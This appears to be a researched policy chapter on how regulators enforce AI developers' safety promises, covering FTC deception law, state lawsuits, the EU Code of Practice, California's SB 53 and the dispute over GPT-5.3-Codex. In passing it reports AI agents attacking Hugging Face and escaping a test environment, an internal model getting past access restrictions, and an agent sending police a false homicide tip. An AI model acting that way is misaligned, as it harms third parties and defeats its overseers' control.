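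## How public authorities turn promises into duties

SB 53, the California law that protects some of these employees, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Authorities can sometimes give a company's promise legal force without a new law like this. American consumer regulators can treat a broken promise as deception, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies may sign to show they are obeying its AI Act. These approaches differ in what the authority must prove, how much information it can demand and how much a company can lose.

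### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban is much older than the AI industry, but it applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses. Under a policy from 1983, the FTC has to show three things to prove deception:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers.
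- A customer who behaved reasonably would have been misled.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect whether people bought or used the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how a broken promise can become expensive. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted a legal order about its future conduct. The FTC later accused it of breaking that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The order was essential because the FTC can fine a company for disobeying an order, but usually not for a first deceptive statement.

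The FTC has a harder time enforcing a promise about AI safety than a promise about privacy. If a developer tells customers that an outside auditor checks its controls every year but has never hired one, the FTC has a simple case. But if the developer claims to have "robust" controls, the FTC has to establish what a reasonable customer would take that to mean.

Materiality is also a problem when a promise protects people who are not customers. A business that buys a programming assistant may not care whether the developer's test models can break into other companies. The FTC generally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but a developer could try to show that its customers would have bought the product anyway. The FTC can also call a practice unfair without finding a broken promise, but it then has to show that the practice causes consumers substantial harm that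 they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies may have made the White House Accord enforceable by publicly announcing their commitments, since the FTC could act if they broke them. It also asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a company that passed its audit would be safe from prosecution. The Accord doesn't specify either. A company that did everything its auditor asked could therefore still have to defend itself, while one that kept its promises in form only might face no case.

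### The FTC's inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is examining allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. It wants records of safety incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It would need both to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

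On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had not announced a date for the testimony or any formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). An investigation is not an accusation of lawbreaking, but Anthropic warned investors that this one might force it to change how it designs its models.

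METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, is also part of the inquiry. This could help the FTC, because METR has seen evidence that OpenAI kept out of the public report. But if developers expect an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator, they may show evaluators less. A legal right of access would avoid this problem.

State attorneys general can also enforce consumer law, and most of them can seek fines for a first violation. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Each state filed in its own courts, so eight judges could reach different conclusions about similar claims. In an unusually ambitious demand, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless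 it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General (2026) cites the company's web page on parental controls in its first footnote, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." In a consumer case, the state usually tries to prove that something the company said was false. Florida is also investigating the shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to it.

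The attack on Hugging Face has led to a different kind of inquiry. In August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment really was (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The group told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena in early October. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models, but does not name the law that OpenAI may have broken.

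These cases may produce better evidence than any pledge has, because a subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would not publish voluntarily. But the claims are so far unproven, and most of the evidence will stay confidential unless a case goes to trial or a settlement makes it public.

### The EU Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice that explains how a company can fulfil them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way.

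The Code's transparency chapter contains a standard form for details such as a model's size, the computing power used to train it and the energy consumed. The form covers much of the information that developers withheld from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Under the Code, they give this information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and some of it to businesses that build on the model. The Code encourages them to consider publishing it but does not require them to. Google's worry that competitors could reconstruct its methods is therefore no reason to withhold the information from regulators.

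The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it have to assess four dangers in every such model, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, and normally bring in independent evaluators. A company can go without outsiders if it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. (The Code's third chapter is about copyright.)

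More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral signed even though it had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

If a company signs the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Commission focuses on whether the company follows the Code, and may count this in its favour when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to prove by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Meta refused, so outsiders have no agreed text to hold it to.

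The Commission said that, in the first year, it would not treat a signatory as having broken the Code for failing to carry out everything immediately, provided that the signatory acted in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

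Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Commission spent two years on its case against X under another law, the Digital Services Act, before fining the company €120 million in December 2025. The public also won't see much of the work. If the AI Office finds a weak test in a confidential report and the company fixes it, people may be safer without learning that anything was wrong.

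### What the American states require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, which followed in September 2025, requires transparency and lets companies choose their safeguards.

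*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who regulate early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, which the state can use to write better laws later.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model. The table compares them with the EU's rules. A dash means that the table's published sources do not state the penalty.

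| Law | Who is covered | What must be published | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to manage the risk | The AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases under the Code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
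| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | A safety framework, the reasons for any major change to it, and a report with each new model | The state's Attorney General; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the state's Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
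| Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Developers of large frontier models | A safety framework | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | – |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted in 2026 | Auditors of AI systems | A state register of auditors | The state sets standards for auditors | – |

The same model can exceed the EU's computing threshold but not California's. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the EU's threshold but only 60% of the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 also counts later training, so the model would exceed California's threshold if post-training used more than another 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

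Illinois has revived one of the main ideas in the bill that Newsom vetoed, compulsory outside audits. California adopted two laws on AI auditing in 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules on their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". The laws could also help signatories of the White House Accord, which requires an independent auditor without defining independence. If they chose an auditor from California's register, that auditor would at least meet a definition the companies had not set themselves.

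A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. If its framework required a safeguard that would take another two weeks to build, and each week's delay cost $10 million in sales, it would save $19 million by releasing the model without the safeguard and paying the Californian maximum. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so a long breach might cost several million dollars, but a company that considered only the fine would still often do better to break its framework. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on companies' fear of a public lawsuit by the state.

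### One promise, from Seoul to Sacramento

The promise to publish a safety framework has passed through all of these stages except consumer law, and each text added something different.

At Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed on what a framework should contain and set a deadline, so outsiders could count which companies were late. But late companies faced no consequences, and the text allowed a company to weaken its framework if it explained why.

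The Code of Practice added a regulator, the AI Office, to receive the framework. A company has to finish the framework before releasing a model with systemic risk, give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days, and review it at least once a year. The Code also specifies which risks the framework has to cover, so a company can't leave out manipulation even if it finds the subject difficult. The Code is weaker than the Seoul promise on public disclosure, because it requires companies to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

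SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislators' reason, given in the law's opening findings, was that although the major developers were already publishing frameworks, not all of them were providing consistent and sufficient information.

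The largest change in SB 53 is the requirement that companies comply with their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company in the United States that ignored its framework could expect criticism and possibly a deception case. In California, failing to follow the framework is now itself a violation, and the state doesn't have to show that any customer was misled. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about compliance. A company that redacts part of its framework must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Outsiders still cannot read the redacted text, but an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true.

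SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside testers and the risks of models that only its staff use. It doesn't require those approaches to be good, so a company could comply by truthfully describing a weak approach to all ten. The Code has much stricter requirements for content, but California's are stricter for publication, so readers learn the most from a company that is subject to both.

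### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

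The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards to stop a model at that level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the system card, where it had explained what it meant.

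Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of independent work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of autonomy. It had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

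SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework itself. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI would lose on that point even if it had sincerely believed its own reading.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the legal complaint by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before releasing the model. The law lets a company change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The Midas Project would then have had only a policy disagreement with OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

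The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint remains an allegation. SB 53 still made a difference, because the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of an offence, not just a broken promise, and OpenAI had to explain in public how it interpreted its own text. But the case also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a developer can be caught breaking a promise to apply a particular safeguard at a particular threshold, but probably not a promise to take "appropriate measures".

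### Where duties have not improved disclosure

The public learned about the incidents of 2026 from company posts, victims, researchers and reporters. It learned almost nothing from mandatory reports, which California exempts from its public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may know more, which is valuable in an emergency, but on present evidence the reporting duty has given the public no better information about incidents than the voluntary pledges have.

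The same is true of models that only a company's staff use. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The public learned about the OpenAI model that got past restrictions on outside access because the company chose to write about it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each model by the day they release it, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Google and Meta have both failed to publish promised or expected documents on time, so the deadline is an improvement in principle. But developers can use an ordinary system card as the report, and the summaries don't have to include enough detail to repeat a test. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index is too old to show the law's effect.

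SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their voluntary policies. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic removed its strongest promise to pause. Two months earlier, the company had published a separate compliance framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company with two such documents can therefore make its boldest promises in the one the state doesn't enforce. Outsiders have to check which document contains a promise before they accuse the company of a violation.

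### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics of regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome an expensive duty because they can afford lawyers and auditors that their smaller competitors can't. These companies may also persuade legislators to remove provisions that would inconvenience them.

SB 53 largely avoids the problem of high compliance costs, though the worry is reasonable in general. A company with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to write a framework or publish risk assessments, even if it trains a model above the threshold. It still has to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Large developers had mostly been writing frameworks and system cards already, so the law adds less to their costs than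 it otherwise would. Illinois's annual audits will be a better test of the worry about costs, because an audit may cost a company just above the legal limits nearly as much as it costs OpenAI.

There is better evidence that the industry weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts would also have let the Attorney General update the definitions, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. Compromise is normal in legislation, and a bill as strong as SB 1047 might also have been vetoed. But the law's most important requirement is still that companies follow rules they wrote themselves.

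People also move between government and AI companies. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one is now at the Californian office that receives incident reports, one is at Anthropic, and an adviser is at OpenAI. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose these moves, and few people know the subject well enough to do such work. But a government that relies on a small group of experts should expect some of them to be considering their next job when they give advice.

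Voluntary pledges are no safer from industry capture than legislation, which at least requires a public vote. The Cato Institute points out that smaller and future companies had no part in writing the White House Accord, though courts might one day treat it as the standard for the whole industry.

### Conflicting rules and laws that age

A company that operates in every state could face 50 sets of rules, though state rules for frontier models have so far conflicted only modestly. California, New York and Illinois all require a published framework, and a company can satisfy all three with one document if it meets the strictest version of each requirement. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three laws could amount to a "de facto" national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common rules everywhere. Some differences will remain, such as deadlines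 for reporting incidents. California has tried to reduce duplication by barring its cities and counties from regulating how developers manage catastrophic risks, and by allowing a suitable federal rule to replace its incident reporting system.

Keeping the laws up to date is harder. A fixed computing threshold may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and may later cover routine ones. Critics had already raised this objection to SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 requires a state department to review the main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass any change. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new Act.

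SB 53's definition of an incident is arguably already out of date, since it did not clearly cover most of the break-ins in the law's first year. This supports the critics, though a more flexible law could solve the problem as well as having no law could. For example, a duty to explain current practice still applies when the practice changes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that is often sceptical of regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

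### Federal resistance

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The Federal Communications Commission had also asked whether it could override state laws on AI, and California's attorney general and 23 others objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

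An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one by statute, and a court could strike one down. SB 53 does not apply where federal law takes precedence. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a developer might avoid part of the law through its government work. Companies have to follow the state laws until Congress or the courts act, but those planning for 2028 cannot be sure that Illinois's audits will ever begin.

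There is a good argument for national rules, since a model released in California is available in Kansas the same day. Several supporters of the state laws accept this argument, and Newsom asked for federal regulation when he signed the auditor laws. Supporters object to removing the state duties before anything replaces them. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the White House Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

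The federal government has not always left AI companies alone. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also helps lead a presidential task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia, the White House called such reporting "not optional". The Cato Institute worries about this power because nobody has defined what the government may do to a company that disobeys. It cites export controls on Anthropic's models as an example. A statute would limit the government as well as the companies.

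Opposition to state action also doesn't follow party lines. The attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October came from both parties, and most of their states had voted for Trump. Kris Kobach of Kansas, a Republican, said they were "not going to hold [their] breath" for Congress.
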